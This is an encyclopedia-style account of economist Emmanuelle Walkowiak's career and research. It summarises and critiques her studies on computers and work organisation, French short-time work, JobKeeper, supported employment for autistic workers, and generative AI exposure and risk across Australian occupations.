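# Emmanuelle Walkowiak: career and research of a labour economist at RMIT University

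## Training in Paris and research on computers at work, 2001 to 2014

Emmanuelle Walkowiak is a French-trained labour economist and a Vice-Chancellor's Senior Research Fellow at RMIT University in Melbourne. She studies how new technology changes the way firms organise work, and which workers get the better jobs as a result. She first studied computers in French industrial firms, then autistic employees in Australia, and since 2023 has studied generative AI.

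### Education and posts

Walkowiak received a doctorate in economics from the University Paris IX-Dauphine in 2005, according to her RMIT staff profile, *Emmanuelle Walkowiak*. Robert Solow, the Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, gave her the Solow Fellowship of the Cournot Centre for Research in Economics for her work on how people and technology interact in the workplace. She also did research at Princeton, at the University of Westminster in London, and in France at Orléans, Dauphine, Paris 12 and Saclay. The profile gives no dates for the fellowship or these posts.

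Her papers supply some of the missing dates. In February 2004, the title page of Greenan and Walkowiak (2004), *IT and work organisation*, listed her at IRIS, a research centre at Dauphine. Greenan and Walkowiak (2005), *Informatique, organisation du travail et interactions sociales*, listed her at the University of Orléans and the Centre d'Études de l'Emploi, a French centre for employment research. In May 2009, Behaghel, Caroli and Walkowiak (2009), *Do internal labour markets survive in the New Economy?*, listed her at the same centre, but at Paris 12 instead of Orléans. The years she spent at Princeton, Westminster and Saclay remain unknown.

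Walkowiak began publishing before her doctorate. The earliest work listed on *Emmanuelle Walkowiak*, her page in the online economics index RePEc, is a 2001 report with three co-authors on how information technology affects work, occupations and skills.

### A survey of firms and their own employees

Much of the early research rests on the French survey on organisational change and computerisation, known as COI (*Changement organisationnel et informatisation*). The Centre d'Études de l'Emploi coordinated it in 1997 at the request of the labour ministry's statistics directorate. Before then, French statisticians had surveyed firms and employees separately on these subjects. In COI, a manager described the firm's equipment and organisational practices between 1994 and 1997. Interviewers then questioned two or three of the firm's employees, drawn at random from payroll declarations, about their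 jobs: how much initiative they had, whom they talked to, what set their pace of work and which machines they used.

The double design has two advantages. Greenan and Walkowiak argue that employees describing a single job give more objective information than managers, who may want to make their firm look modern. The employee interview also records age, schooling, seniority and family background, so researchers can check whether computer users differ from their colleagues in other ways. However, interviewers sought only people who had been on the payroll a year earlier, so the data leave out recent recruits and most temporary workers.

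RMIT says Walkowiak was part of a research group that worked on the design and use of the survey, but it does not specify a round. The 1997 round took place four years before her first listed publication, so she may only have used its data. She then worked on COI-COSA, a three-year project on the spread of information technology and the reorganisation of workplaces. France's National Agency of Research funded it with €200,000, and four research centres took part. RMIT calls her the project's "principal investigator" in one place and "co-investigator" in another.

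She was also scientific coordinator for one French partner in WORKS (Work Organisation and Restructuring in a Knowledge Society), a project in 13 EU countries that received €3.8 million from the European Commission. She worked there under Nathalie Greenan, an economist at the Centre d'Études de l'Emploi and her co-author on several papers from these years.

### Why computers and new work practices go together

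By 2000 economists had noticed that firms with many computers also tended to have flatter hierarchies, more teamwork and more autonomous staff. The usual explanation was complementarity. Two practices are complementary when each raises the return to the other. If *f*(*c*, *p*) is a firm's output, with *c* = 1 when it has computers and *p* = 1 when it has the new work practices, then complementarity means:

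*f*(1,1) − *f*(0,0) > [*f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0)] + [*f*(0,1) − *f*(0,0)]

Adopting both yields more than the sum of adopting each alone, so a sensible firm adopts them together.

Greenan and Walkowiak suspected that this explanation was incomplete, because firms do not hand out computers at random. The economist Alan Krueger had estimated in 1993 that computer users earned 10 to 15% more than other workers, but later researchers who used better controls or followed people over time put the premium at around 2%. Most of the original premium had reflected which workers got computers. Firms may also have picked the same favoured workers for computers and for the more interesting jobs, in which case the two would appear together even if neither made the other more productive.

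Greenan and Walkowiak thought these people stood out for their social capital, which they defined as the human capital a person can access by interacting with others. A well-connected employee gets help with a new machine and gets more out of a job that depends on talking to people. COI does not record who knows whom, so the two researchers had to use indirect signs of social capital, including gender, nationality, seniority, parents' occupations and career path.

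Their sample held 4,067 employees of 2,330 industrial firms with at least 50 staff. About 60% used a computer, ranging from 92% of executives to 21% of unskilled manual workers. The researchers first compared users with non-users on twelve features of the job. They then repeated the comparison after matching computer users to non-users with similar personal and firm characteristics. If a gap remains after matching, differences in the characteristics the survey measured do not explain it.

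For the whole sample, the gaps between users and non-users in Greenan and Walkowiak were as follows, in percentage points.

| Feature of the job | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent meetings | 35 | 14 |
| Communication outside the firm | 29 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 28 | 6 |
| Communication with other departments | 26 | 9 |
| Supervising others | 22 | 6 |
| Written instructions | 21 | 4 |
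| Group work | 11 | 11 |
| Training new staff | 10 | 8 |
| Communication with close colleagues | 10 | 8 |
| High work intensity | 10 | 10 |
| Communication with superiors | 9 | 6 |

The twelfth feature, following quality standards, showed no significant gap either way.

For autonomy, often presented as a benefit of computers, the gap shrank from 28 points to 6, while for work intensity it did not change. The authors counted work as intense when machines and customers both set its pace, and such work was associated with computer use regardless of who the user was. They concluded that the technology directly intensified work among production staff, while its link with communication and autonomy was due in good part to selection. They also attributed the link with group work to selection. The table does not support this for the whole sample, where the gap stayed at 11 points, but the gap narrowed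 from 10 points to 6 among skilled manual workers and lost significance among unskilled ones.

A comparison with automated machines strengthens the case by showing that matching did not simply shrink every estimate. Among production staff, it reduced machine users' lead in following quality standards only from 17 points to 16 and left their lead in training newcomers at 12. Firms seem to have assigned automated machines according to the job and computers according to the person. The typical computer user was well educated, had worked at the firm for a long time, was rising within it, and had a father who was a manager or a technician.

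Women and foreign nationals were at a disadvantage in this sample. Women had less autonomy than comparable men, supervised others less, worked less in groups and attended fewer meetings. Some economists had expected the new forms of organisation, which emphasised communication, to improve women's opportunities.

Greenan and Walkowiak call the matched gap a causal effect, which is too strong. Matching removes only measured differences, and computer users may still differ from the matched non-users in ambition or talent. The data come from a single year, so firms may instead have given computers to people whose jobs were already autonomous. The fall in the gap from 28 points to 6 cannot be attributed to social capital alone, since they also matched on schooling and training. Some of the fall is due to occupation, because executives tend to have both computers and autonomy. Among skilled manual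 workers, the gap was 14 points before matching and 10 after. The study does establish that a simple correlation between computers and better jobs overstates the effect of computers.

The English version of February 2004 used the same sample and reached the same main conclusions. In both versions, Greenan and Walkowiak accept that such correlations give only "presumptions" of complementarity.

### Promotion or hiring

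Firms that choose carefully who gets a computer must also decide where to find the skills to use it. They can train and promote their own people, which economists call an internal labour market, or they can hire outsiders and let others go. Around 2000, many commentators expected the "new economy" to end internal labour markets because they thought new skills now mattered more than long service.

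Walkowiak tested this with Luc Behaghel and Eve Caroli, two other economists then working in Paris. They published the result in *Oxford Economic Papers* as *Information and communication technologies and skill upgrading* (Behaghel, Caroli and Walkowiak, 2012). The figures below come from the 2009 working paper, which gives the data and estimates in full.

Behaghel and colleagues combined five official data sources on technology, staffing, hires and departures, and training for 1,114 French establishments between 1996 and 1998. They classified about a third of the establishments as technology-intensive, meaning that at least 5% of workers used the internet or at least 20% used an intranet in 1998.

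None of the sources recorded promotions, so the authors worked them out from the rest. Let *m* be the number of managers and *n* the total workforce, with 0 for the start of the period and 1 for the end. Let *h* and *e* be managers hired and managers who left, and *H* and *E* the same for all staff. The change in the managers' share that hiring and departures alone would have produced is:

(*m*₀ + *h* − *e*) / (*n*₀ + *H* − *E*) − *m*₀ / *n*₀

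The change due to movements inside the firm is:

(*m*₁ − *h* + *e*) / (*n*₁ − *H* + *E*) − *m*₀ / *n*₀

For example, suppose a plant has 100 staff at both dates and its managers rise from 20 to 24. If it hired three managers and lost two, outside recruitment accounts for one point of the four-point rise in managers' share of staff, and promotion accounts for the other three. The two parts add up to the total change exactly when total employment is constant, and roughly otherwise.

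The share of managers and professionals grew by 1.13 percentage points more in technology-intensive establishments than elsewhere. Internal moves contributed 0.80 points and external moves 0.30, though the external contribution was only weakly significant. The share of clerks fell by 0.65 points, almost entirely through internal moves. According to a 2011 abstract, two-thirds of the overall skill upgrading came from promotion and one-third from hiring and firing (Behaghel, Caroli and Walkowiak (2011), *Information and communication technologies and skill upgrading*).

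Firms might also update their skills by replacing workers with others at the same level. The paper measured this as excess turnover, meaning movements beyond those needed to change the size of a group. A group that hires ten people and loses eight has grown by two, so 16 of its 18 movements are excess. Excess turnover had no significant link with technology in the sample as a whole, but technology-intensive establishments gave between two and just over three more hours of training per worker, depending on the occupation.

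Manufacturing accounted for 80% of employment in the sample, against 20% in the French economy, so the authors also analysed the two sectors separately. Promotion outweighed hiring in both. Training rose with technology for every occupational group in manufacturing, but the only clear increase in services was in training hours for manual workers. Staff turnover was much higher in services, which may have made employers there reluctant to pay for training.

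Behaghel and colleagues state that their estimates do not prove causation. A thriving firm might buy computers and also spend more on its employees. French law added to the problem by requiring firms to spend at least 1.5% of the wage bill on training, so a growing wage bill by itself raised training spending. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on firms already spending more than 2%, and the results barely changed. They interpret the results cautiously as showing that internal labour markets and information technology can coexist, and more boldly as suggesting that technology is unlikely to have done internal labour markets much harm.

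The cautious reading is secure, but the bolder one assumes that the two groups of firms have no large hidden differences. It also relies on the promotion figures, which are calculated as a remainder, so the method would count senior technicians as promoted even if their firm had only changed their title to manager.

The result does not readily apply to other countries. Using German data, Thomas Bauer and Stefan Bender had found in 2004 that firms adjusted to new technology mostly by hiring and firing. Behaghel and colleagues suggest that German employers can judge outside candidates by their apprenticeship certificates, whereas French employers have less information and find it safer to promote someone they know.

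### Working life in Europe and help between colleagues

Walkowiak then moved from studying French firms to studying working life across Europe, with Greenan and the economist Ekaterina Kalugina. The three had written about trends in European work organisation in 2007. In a 2014 article in *Industrial and Corporate Change*, they examined whether the quality of working life improved between 1995 and 2005 in the EU-15, the countries that made up the European Union before its 2004 enlargement.

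The answer to such a question depends on what counts as quality. In the 1997 French data, computer users had more autonomy but also more intense work, so the same job could score as better or worse according to the weight given to each. A comparison across ten years can establish a trend, but it cannot by itself show that technology caused it, because much else changed in European labour markets over the same decade, including the mix of industries and the make-up of the workforce.

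In a smaller line of research, Walkowiak studied help between colleagues, which the 2005 study had relied on but not observed. In 2007 she, Marc-Arthur Diaye and M. Bouamoud presented a paper on whether informal help at work comes from employees' own initiative or from the way firms design their organisation. EconPapers dates the resulting article, written with Rahma Daly and Diaye and published in the *Journal of Accounting & Organizational Change*, to 2019. It examined instead how giving and receiving help affect effort and wages. Causation is hard to establish here too, because people who work hard may attract requests for help, and people who struggle may receive more of it.

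## From short-time work in France to neurodivergent workers in Australia, 2006 to 2023

While studying computers and promotion, Walkowiak also researched how firms manage their staff when orders fall. The French labour ministry paid €33,000 for an evaluation of the country's short-time work scheme between 1995 and 2005, and RMIT names her as its principal investigator. Under such a scheme, a firm cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state pays part of the lost wages. Her co-authors were Oana Calavrezo, then a doctoral student at Orléans, and Richard Duhautois, an economist at the Centre d'Études de l'Emploi. Their first papers appeared in 2006.

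### How short-time work operates

Take a workshop with 100 employees who each work 35 hours a week for €8 an hour. Orders fall by a fifth. The owner can dismiss 20 people or cut everyone to 28 hours. Calavrezo, Duhautois and Walkowiak (2010), in *Short-Time Compensation and Establishment Exit*, set out the French rules that applied from 2001. An employee received at least €4.42 for each lost hour. In a firm of this size the state paid €2.44 of that and the employer €1.98. Leaving aside payroll taxes, redundancy pay and unemployment benefit, the weekly figures are:

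| | Before | 20 dismissals | Short-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Wages for hours worked | €28,000 | €22,400 | €22,400 |
| Employer's share of compensation | – | – | €1,386 |
| State's share of compensation | – | – | €1,708 |
| Weekly pay of each employee | €280 | €280 | €255 |

Short-time work costs this owner €1,386 a week more than dismissals would, but the firm avoids a redundancy procedure and still has its trained staff when orders recover. Keeping trained staff matters most to firms that fill skilled jobs by promotion, as Walkowiak, Behaghel and Caroli found many French firms did.

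If orders do not recover, the money only postpones the dismissals. It also keeps people at a failing firm while healthier employers are looking for staff. The British researcher Paul Blyton suggested in 1985 that short-time work might endanger a firm in a long recession by letting managers put off hard decisions. Some of the money also goes to firms that would have kept their staff anyway. IZA World of Labor's *Short-time work compensation schemes and employment* adds that these schemes may make it harder for freelancers and part-time job seekers to find work.

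### Fewer users, and no protection from redundancy

The French scheme was shrinking when the three economists began studying it. The number of individual work sites authorised to use it fell from 34,000 in 1996 to 5,000 in 2005. One cause was the 35-hour week. Firms that adopted it could also negotiate hours that varied with demand, and a decree of June 2001 required them to use that flexibility before they asked for short-time work.

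Calavrezo, Duhautois and Walkowiak (2009), in *The Substitution of Worksharing and Short-Time Compensation in France*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in establishments affected by a reform with the change in unaffected ones. They found that the 35-hour week had partly replaced short-time work. Until 2000, firms used short-time work more when growth was weak, but afterwards they could no longer use it as a routine way to adjust hours.

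The scheme's official purpose was to prevent redundancies. Calavrezo, Duhautois and Walkowiak (2009), in *The Short-Time Compensation Program in France*, followed more than 36,000 establishments with at least 50 employees from 1996 to 2004, a total of 204,000 yearly observations. Their statistical model accounted for differences between establishments that used the scheme and those that did not, including fixed differences that the data did not record. They found that short-time work did not protect employees from redundancy, and that establishments that used it more laid off more people.

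The authors offered several explanations in which short-time work does not cause the layoffs. Firms may have turned to it as a last resort before layoffs that were coming anyway. Some may have been in long-term decline, although the law reserved the scheme for temporary difficulties. Others may have used it to calm staff before planned redundancies, or to reassure shareholders, since an authorisation looked like a kind of state guarantee.

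### Did users close more often?

A scheme that fails to prevent redundancies might still keep an establishment open and so save the remaining jobs. The 2010 paper tested this for 2000 to 2005. Calavrezo and colleagues merged six sets of administrative data into annual files of 560,000 to 710,000 establishments, of which about 3,000 to 4,000 a year had an authorisation. They counted an establishment as closed if it ceased activity, and excluded it if another company had absorbed its parent firm.

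The difficulty is that firms in trouble are the ones that apply. French law required applicants to show that business was bad. In 2002, establishments whose parent firms were near the top for growth in value added (sales minus bought-in goods and services) had less than a fifth of the odds of using the scheme that those at the bottom had. Establishments that used the scheme were also larger and older, and more often in manufacturing and outside the Paris region.

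The authors used matching, as Greenan and Walkowiak had for computer users, but matched on a single number. This was each establishment's propensity score, its probability of using short-time work given its recorded characteristics *X*:

*p*(*X*) = Pr(short-time work | *X*)

The characteristics included size, age, industry, region, restructuring, the share of women, and the parent firm's productivity and growth. From 2002 the authors could add the skills of the workforce. They then paired each user with the non-user whose score was closest, and accepted a pair only if the two scores differed by no more than 0.0001. The estimated effect is the average difference in closure within the *N* pairs:

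effect = (1/*N*) Σ (*E*ᵢ − *E*ₘ₍ᵢ₎)

Here *E*ᵢ is 1 if user *i* closed and 0 if it did not, and *m*(*i*) is its match.

Users were more likely than their matches to close the following year. The difference was 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the year, with the shorter list of characteristics, and 1.4 to 3.3 with the longer list. The lowest figure is probably for 2000, when the register recorded hardly any closures for the next year. The authors found no effect within the same year, which they attributed to late registration, and a smaller, less regular effect after two years.

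Large establishments took longer to close. Among those with at least 50 employees in 2002, about 500 of which used the scheme, the study found no effect after one year but an effect of 4.8 points after two. The authors point out that French law required a firm of that size to prepare a formal plan before dismissing ten or more people within 30 days.

Among establishments still open at the end of 2002, 8.8% of short-time work users closed in 2003, against 5.1% of non-users, a gap of 3.8 points from unrounded figures. The gap could reflect the effect of short-time work, the poor health of the firms that asked for it, or both. Matching on the longer list reduced it only to 3.3 points, a smaller reduction than one would expect given that users were in visibly worse shape. The measures may have been too coarse, because they described the parent firm over a whole year, while a single plant can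 lose its main customer in a month.

Before they authorised short-time work, local officials examined order books, visited firms and talked to staff representatives. The researchers' data included none of this information.

Calavrezo and colleagues divided French *départements* (roughly, counties) into those that authorised short-time work often and those that did so rarely. Users closed more often than non-users in both groups, by 3.5 points where authorisation was frequent and 3.6 to 3.9 where it was rare. The researchers took this as confirmation that they had dealt with selection, but the test is weaker than that, because hidden distress would also produce a positive gap in both groups if it drove applications everywhere.

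The small sums involved also make a large causal effect less likely. The state spent €16.6 million on the scheme in 2005, or about €3,300 for each establishment with an authorisation, which seems too little to save many of them or cause many to close. Blyton's mechanism remains possible, but the data cannot separate it from selection. The paper does support the more modest conclusion that, between 2000 and 2005, an authorisation for short-time work was a sign that an establishment was more likely to close.

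The timing of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Short-Time Compensation and Establishment Survival*, an earlier extended abstract by the same three authors, reported a 3% rise in closures during 2002 itself. The finished paper, based on differently cleaned data, places the effect in 2003.

Later research on France, covering a different period, was more favourable to short-time work. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The heterogeneous impact of short-time work*, studied the recession of 2008 and 2009 and used geographical differences in how the scheme operated to isolate its effect. They found that short-time work saved jobs in firms whose revenue had collapsed, but reduced hours without saving jobs in firms with milder losses. Nevoux, writing for the Banque de France (2019), estimated that the scheme saved 30,000 jobs between 2009 and 2010. About 4% of employees were on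 short time in 2009.

This evidence is better at showing cause and effect, but it does not refute the earlier papers. A sudden worldwide recession hit many sound firms, whereas the few thousand firms using the scheme in the early 2000s may have included many in lasting decline. Habitual use also remains a concern. According to *The inefficiency of regular reliance on short-time work*, the French reforms that followed the recession mainly benefited large firms that used the scheme regularly to cover seasonal swings.

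The 2010 paper is Walkowiak's most cited work in RePEc, with 60 of her 162 citations as of May 2026. Her h-index there was 6, meaning six of her works had at least six citations each. The paper benefited from its timing, because it came out when governments had just expanded short-time work, and economists returned to the subject during the pandemic. RePEc counts only part of the economics literature, so it understates the reach of her articles in management and autism journals.

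### JobKeeper as short-time work

Australia had no comparable tradition. In March 2020 its government introduced JobKeeper, a wage subsidy for businesses affected by COVID-19, which ran for a year. Walkowiak (2021) analysed it as a short-time work programme in *JobKeeper*, an article in the *Australian Journal of Public Administration*. In their own *JobKeeper*, Cassells and Duncan (2020) had already called the scheme Australia's first short-time wage subsidy.

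Her article used pre-pandemic evaluations of job retention schemes from other countries to forecast the effects of JobKeeper, given how generous it was, how fast it responded, how the government ran it and who qualified. She expected it to protect jobs and incomes, but also to have drawbacks. It might keep employees in their current jobs when they would be better matched elsewhere, which would slow the recovery. Because it made eligible workers cheaper to employ than ineligible ones, it might also deepen the divide between secure and insecure workers. Temporary visa holders were at particular risk of losing their jobs.

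JobKeeper did not depend on lost hours, which limits the comparison with France. In the workshop above, the employer receives no subsidy for an employee who goes back to 35 hours. *How Many Jobs Did JobKeeper Keep?* (2020) explains that under JobKeeper an employer initially received $1,500 a fortnight for each eligible employee, whatever hours they worked. Employers therefore had less reason to report how much work had disappeared, and the state paid for many jobs that were not at risk. Some part-time staff received more than their normal pay.

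Borland and Hunt (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *JobKeeper* after reviewing the evidence. They found that the programme limited job losses and stimulated the economy, but that each job saved was expensive because the programme was not narrowly targeted. They accepted that nobody could have designed a more targeted programme in the time available. They also recommended that Australia consider setting up a short-time work scheme, which implies that JobKeeper was not quite one.

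Walkowiak's general warning about side effects was reasonable, but one such effect does not appear to have occurred inside firms. Having eligible staff does not seem to have led employers to give their ineligible staff noticeably more or less work. This does not establish what happened to temporary visa holders whose employers let them go.

### From Paris to La Trobe and RMIT

Walkowiak was still at Paris 12 and the Centre d'Études de l'Emploi in June 2010, according to the title page of the paper on closures. In France she also directed a bachelor's degree in business and economics with 450 students. EconPapers lists no journal article by her between 2014 and 2019, and the year she moved to Australia is unclear.

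By 2022 she was at La Trobe University in Melbourne. She won its learning and teaching award that year for designing and teaching a course on the economics of innovation, and represented the economics discipline in a programme on responsible management education. She had moved to RMIT, also in Melbourne, by 12 April 2023, when she last updated her RePEc entry, which lists RMIT as her workplace.

She kept a link with La Trobe as an adjunct research fellow of its Olga Tennison Autism Research Centre, according to *Dr Emmanuelle Walkowiak*, her profile at ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making. At RMIT she belongs to the department of economics, finance and marketing and is an affiliate of the Blockchain Innovation Hub.

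### Autistic workers and digital workplaces

Neurodiversity means variation in how people think and perceive, and includes autism. Walkowiak had long been interested in who gets left out before she took up the subject. She had found in her French research that women and foreign nationals were at a disadvantage in the new forms of work, and in 2009 she and Jean-François Jacques published an article on how social interactions contribute to discrimination in hiring. Autistic people are less likely to have a job, and job interviews test social ease even when the job doesn't require it.

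RMIT's *Staff Profile* lists two articles on neurodiversity that she wrote alone. The first, published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2021, is about including autistic workers in workplaces that are going digital. The second, which the *Human Resource Management Journal* accepted in 2023, uses neurodiversity initiatives as an example to discuss digitalisation and the inclusiveness of personnel practices. Employers choose whether to start such initiatives, so their experience is a poor guide to how autistic people fare at firms with no interest in hiring them. RePEc had recorded three citations of the 2021 article by May 2026.

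Her most concrete evidence comes from a study with five other researchers, *Cost-benefit analysis of a non-government organization and Australian government collaborative supported employment* (Hedley, Hedley and colleagues, 2023). It examined the DXC Dandelion Program, which gives autistic adults up to three years of supported work in information technology, such as software testing or cyber security. The study's 56 participants had an average age of 25, and 86% were men.

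The researchers added up the direct costs of the programme, the gains to participants, and the money the government saved. They then calculated a benefit-cost ratio:

ratio = Σ *B*ₜ/(1 + *r*)ᵗ ÷ Σ *C*ₜ/(1 + *r*)ᵗ

*B*ₜ and *C*ₜ are the benefits and costs in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, which reduces the value of money that arrives later. A programme pays for itself when the ratio is above 1.

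The choice of *r* matters because the support comes first and most of the earnings come later. Suppose a programme costs $100 now and yields $130 in five years. At a discount rate of 3% the ratio is 1.12, but at 7% it is 0.93 and the programme makes a loss. Hedley and colleagues found that Dandelion's ratio stayed above 1 even at higher rates.

The government gained mainly because participants earned more, worked longer hours and drew less in welfare and unemployment payments. The largest benefit went to the participants, through wages and access to the labour market. Most moved into ordinary jobs when the programme ended.

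These savings depend on what the 56 participants would have done without the programme. The researchers compared working in a suitable job with being unemployed or working below one's level of skill. If some participants would have found similar work anyway, the programme produced less of the savings. Finding out how many would require a comparison group of similar people outside the programme. Such a group would be hard to assemble, because someone able and willing to do software testing is more employable than many other autistic job seekers.

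The sample also comes from one programme in one industry. DXC, the company behind it, has counted 350 team members since the programme began in 2014, and says that neurodivergent people often have an exceptional eye for detail. That may describe many of the people it hires, but autistic people vary widely. A result for young men in information technology does not carry over to women, older workers or people who need more support. *The Dandelion Employment Program* (Hedley, Spoor and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report by some of the same researchers, acknowledged support and funding from partners. This raises a possible conflict of interest but does not show who paid for the 2023 analysis. The 2023 evidence suggests that a well-matched programme can repay its cost to the government, which is a good reason to try others and measure them against a comparison group.

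## Research on generative AI at RMIT since 2023

In September 2023 Walkowiak launched FLOW-GenAI (Future of Labour, Organisation and Work with Generative AI), a research initiative at RMIT that she leads. It began within an RMIT group called Digital3. Generative AI produces text, images, video or code in response to instructions, and ChatGPT had brought it to a mass public ten months before the launch. Walkowiak's profile at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) also lists her as an affiliate of the centre.

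Her stated interests changed around this time. The current RMIT page lists the mitigation of AI risks instead of the effect of blockchain on governance, which was on an older page. She defines an AI risk as a hazard, such as a privacy breach or copyright infringement, that arises when a worker uses generative AI for a task.

### Gains and risks from the same work

In *Task-interdependencies between Generative AI and workers*, a three-page article in *Economics Letters*, Walkowiak (2023) argued that a worker and generative AI produce their output jointly. Working this way speeds up some of the worker's tasks but also creates new risks. Her earlier research on social interactions and informal help dealt with what colleagues gain from one another, whereas this article deals with a worker and software.

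The article's keywords include "O-ring", the name of a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. He named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a simplified version, a product requires *n* tasks, and *q*ᵢ is the probability that task *i* goes well. If the product is worth *V* when every task succeeds and nothing otherwise, its expected value is:

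*V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Because the terms multiply, one weak task lowers the value of the whole product. Suppose, using invented figures, that a brochure requires research, text, pictures and a legal check, and is worth $10,000 if all four are sound. If each has a 95% chance of being sound, the expected value is $8,145. If the agency's copywriter uses AI to write the text in half the time, but the chance that the text is sound drops to 76%, the expected value falls to $6,516. The agency then gains only if the time saved is worth more than $1,629.

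A careless agency, whose other three tasks each have an 80% chance of success, loses only $973 from the same drop. Conversely, a novice whose text improves from 76% to 95% with AI adds $1,629 to the careful agency's brochure. This fits Walkowiak's view that generative AI can raise the productivity of less experienced workers.

The simple model does not account for an editor catching the mistake before the brochure is printed. Checking takes time, but it can cost less than the error. The model also does not measure how reliable AI is at any particular task, so it cannot be used to identify which jobs would lose the most.

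In *Generative AI and the Workforce*, also from 2023, Walkowiak and T. MacDonald examined risks in Australian jobs. They counted a task as exposed to generative AI if the technology could at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering quality. They also argued that O\*NET, the American database most researchers use to describe occupations, misses features of Australian jobs that come from collective agreements and regulation.

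Walkowiak's abridged parliamentary submission, *Considered policy needed to ensure GenAI works for all workers*, describes an analysis of the Australian labour market's exposure to eight AI risks, probably this one. She concluded that productivity gains and new risks are inseparable, which is too strong if it means that nobody can reduce the risk and keep the gain. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own computers avoids sending patients' records to an outside company and may still save almost as much time.

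### Responsibility disruption

The most detailed account of these risks is *Generative AI, Work and Risks in Cultural and Creative industries*, a working paper by Walkowiak and Jason Potts, also at RMIT, dated May 2024 and revised that November. Walkowiak and Potts (2024) distinguished two effects of the technology. In "capability disruption", the familiar effect, machines replace people at some tasks and make them faster at others. In "responsibility disruption", a task is separated from the person who used to answer for its result.

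Before generative AI, a journalist normally knew where the facts in her article came from and was accountable for them to an editor, under a professional code and sometimes in court. If a model drafts the article, she may put her name to claims whose origin she doesn't know. Walkowiak and Potts expect such problems to appear first in creative work, because generative AI learns from human culture and produces more of it, and then in other sectors such as consulting, education and health care.

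They probably overstate how closely creative work and responsibility were tied before AI. Ghostwriters write books that carry someone else's name, and newspapers defend libel cases over articles their staff wrote. No one can sue a language model, so a person or a company still has to answer for the result. With AI, though, whoever answers for the work may know less about how it was produced. This claim is narrower than the paper's, but it still raises the question of whether the worker, the employer or the company that supplied the model should pay for a mistake.

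### How GPT-4 scored 593 tasks

Walkowiak and Potts drew their sample of 126 occupations and 593 tasks from the December 2023 edition of the Australian Skills Classification, a government database that lists the tasks in each occupation and the time workers spend on them. The classification separates bloggers, critics and vloggers, whom earlier classifications had grouped together. The sample included programmers, architects and librarians as well as artists. The researchers added eight occupations to the government's list of cultural and creative jobs, including records manager and cyber security analyst.

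They then used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to assess whether generative AI could at least halve the time needed for each task without lowering quality. They gave it a description of each task and a scoring rubric adapted from *GPTs are GPTs*, an influential study led by a team at OpenAI. Exposure was direct if a chatbot or an image or video system could save that much time, and indirect if it would take additional software built on a language model.

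Eight further rubrics covered the risks. A task was exposed to a risk if a worker who used generative AI for it could break Australian laws or regulations as they stood in February 2024. The privacy rubric, for instance, referred to the Privacy Act 1988 and its later amendments. GPT-4 also wrote a short explanation of each score, which the researchers checked by hand.

To get from tasks to occupations, they weighted each task by working time. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the share of time that people in occupation *j* spend on task *i*, and let *D*ᵢ be 1 if the task is exposed and 0 if it is not. Then:

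exposure of occupation *j* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *D*ᵢ

An editor who spends 30% of her time on one exposed task and 20% on another therefore has an exposure of 50%. Where the database didn't list the time spent on tasks, the researchers weighted the tasks equally.

They decided against a survey because they thought that workers and employers knew too little about AI risks and that AI experts knew too little about 126 different jobs. This is reasonable for the legal risks but less convincing for the time AI could save, because Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues drew on a survey of 1,640 workers to update the International Labour Organization's exposure index in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025).

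### What the scores showed

On average, 40% of working time went on tasks exposed to generative AI, 22% directly and 18% indirectly. The results for the eight risks, given as average shares of working time, were as follows. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| AI risk | What could go wrong | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Nobody knows who is responsible for an error | 20% | 10% | 30% |
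| Bias | The output is discriminatory | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers steal data or manipulate a system | 19% | 6% | 25% |
| Intellectual property | The output infringes a copyright, trademark or patent | 21% | 2% | 24% |
| Privacy | The AI reveals personal information | 15% | 8% | 22% |
| Harm | Someone suffers physical or psychological injury | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Misinformation | The output is false or misleading | 16% | 4% | 20% |
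| Professional standards | The AI does work that requires a licence | 11% | 6% | 17% |

The totals sum to 1.87, so the task being done at any given moment of the working day carried, on average, almost two of the eight risks. These occupation-level figures are more reliable than the paper's task-level figures, in which the shares with direct, indirect and no exposure to generative AI add up to only 93%.

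The averages are taken across occupations, although Walkowiak and Potts present them as shares of workers' time. The paper describes no adjustment for how many people do each job, so quilters seem to count as much as software developers. The choice of occupations also affects the averages. Five occupations had more than 80% of their time exposed to generative AI: analyst programmers, developer programmers, digital marketing analysts, records managers and authors. The researchers had added digital marketing analysts and records managers to the official list.

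Singers, composers, exhibition designers and musical instrument makers had no exposure. For composers, this seems to result from the rubric, which covered text, images and video but not music. Suno and Udio, which generate whole songs from written descriptions, were already available when the researchers revised their paper.

Among broader groups of occupations, journalists and other writers had the most direct risk. Misinformation risk covered 75% of their time, accountability risk 64% and bias risk 63%. For graphic and web designers, 58% of their time carried a direct intellectual property risk, but only 8% was directly exposed to generative AI. The two numbers can differ this much because GPT-4 scored the risk of using AI even for tasks where it estimated that AI would save little time.

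In an extreme case, GPT-4 scored three tasks that required negotiation as unexposed to generative AI but identified seven risks in each. Walkowiak and Potts concluded that a task can be risky even when AI brings no benefit. This finding complicates Walkowiak's claim that gains and risks are inseparable. The risks would arise only if workers used AI for these tasks anyway, which some may do out of habit or because they misjudge what it is good at.

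The researchers also concluded that the content of a job affects its risk more than the kind of AI does. Taking minutes relies on text, and documenting an event with a camera relies on images and sound, yet they assigned all eight risks to both tasks.

### Five groups of occupations

Walkowiak and Potts reduced 30 exposure measures to three with principal component analysis, a technique that compresses correlated measures into a few uncorrelated ones. The three measured how much risk an occupation had, whether the risk was direct or indirect, and whether it mainly concerned business (intellectual property, harm and cybersecurity) or society (bias and misinformation). The researchers then repeatedly merged the most similar occupations until they had five groups.

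| Group | Examples | Pattern | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
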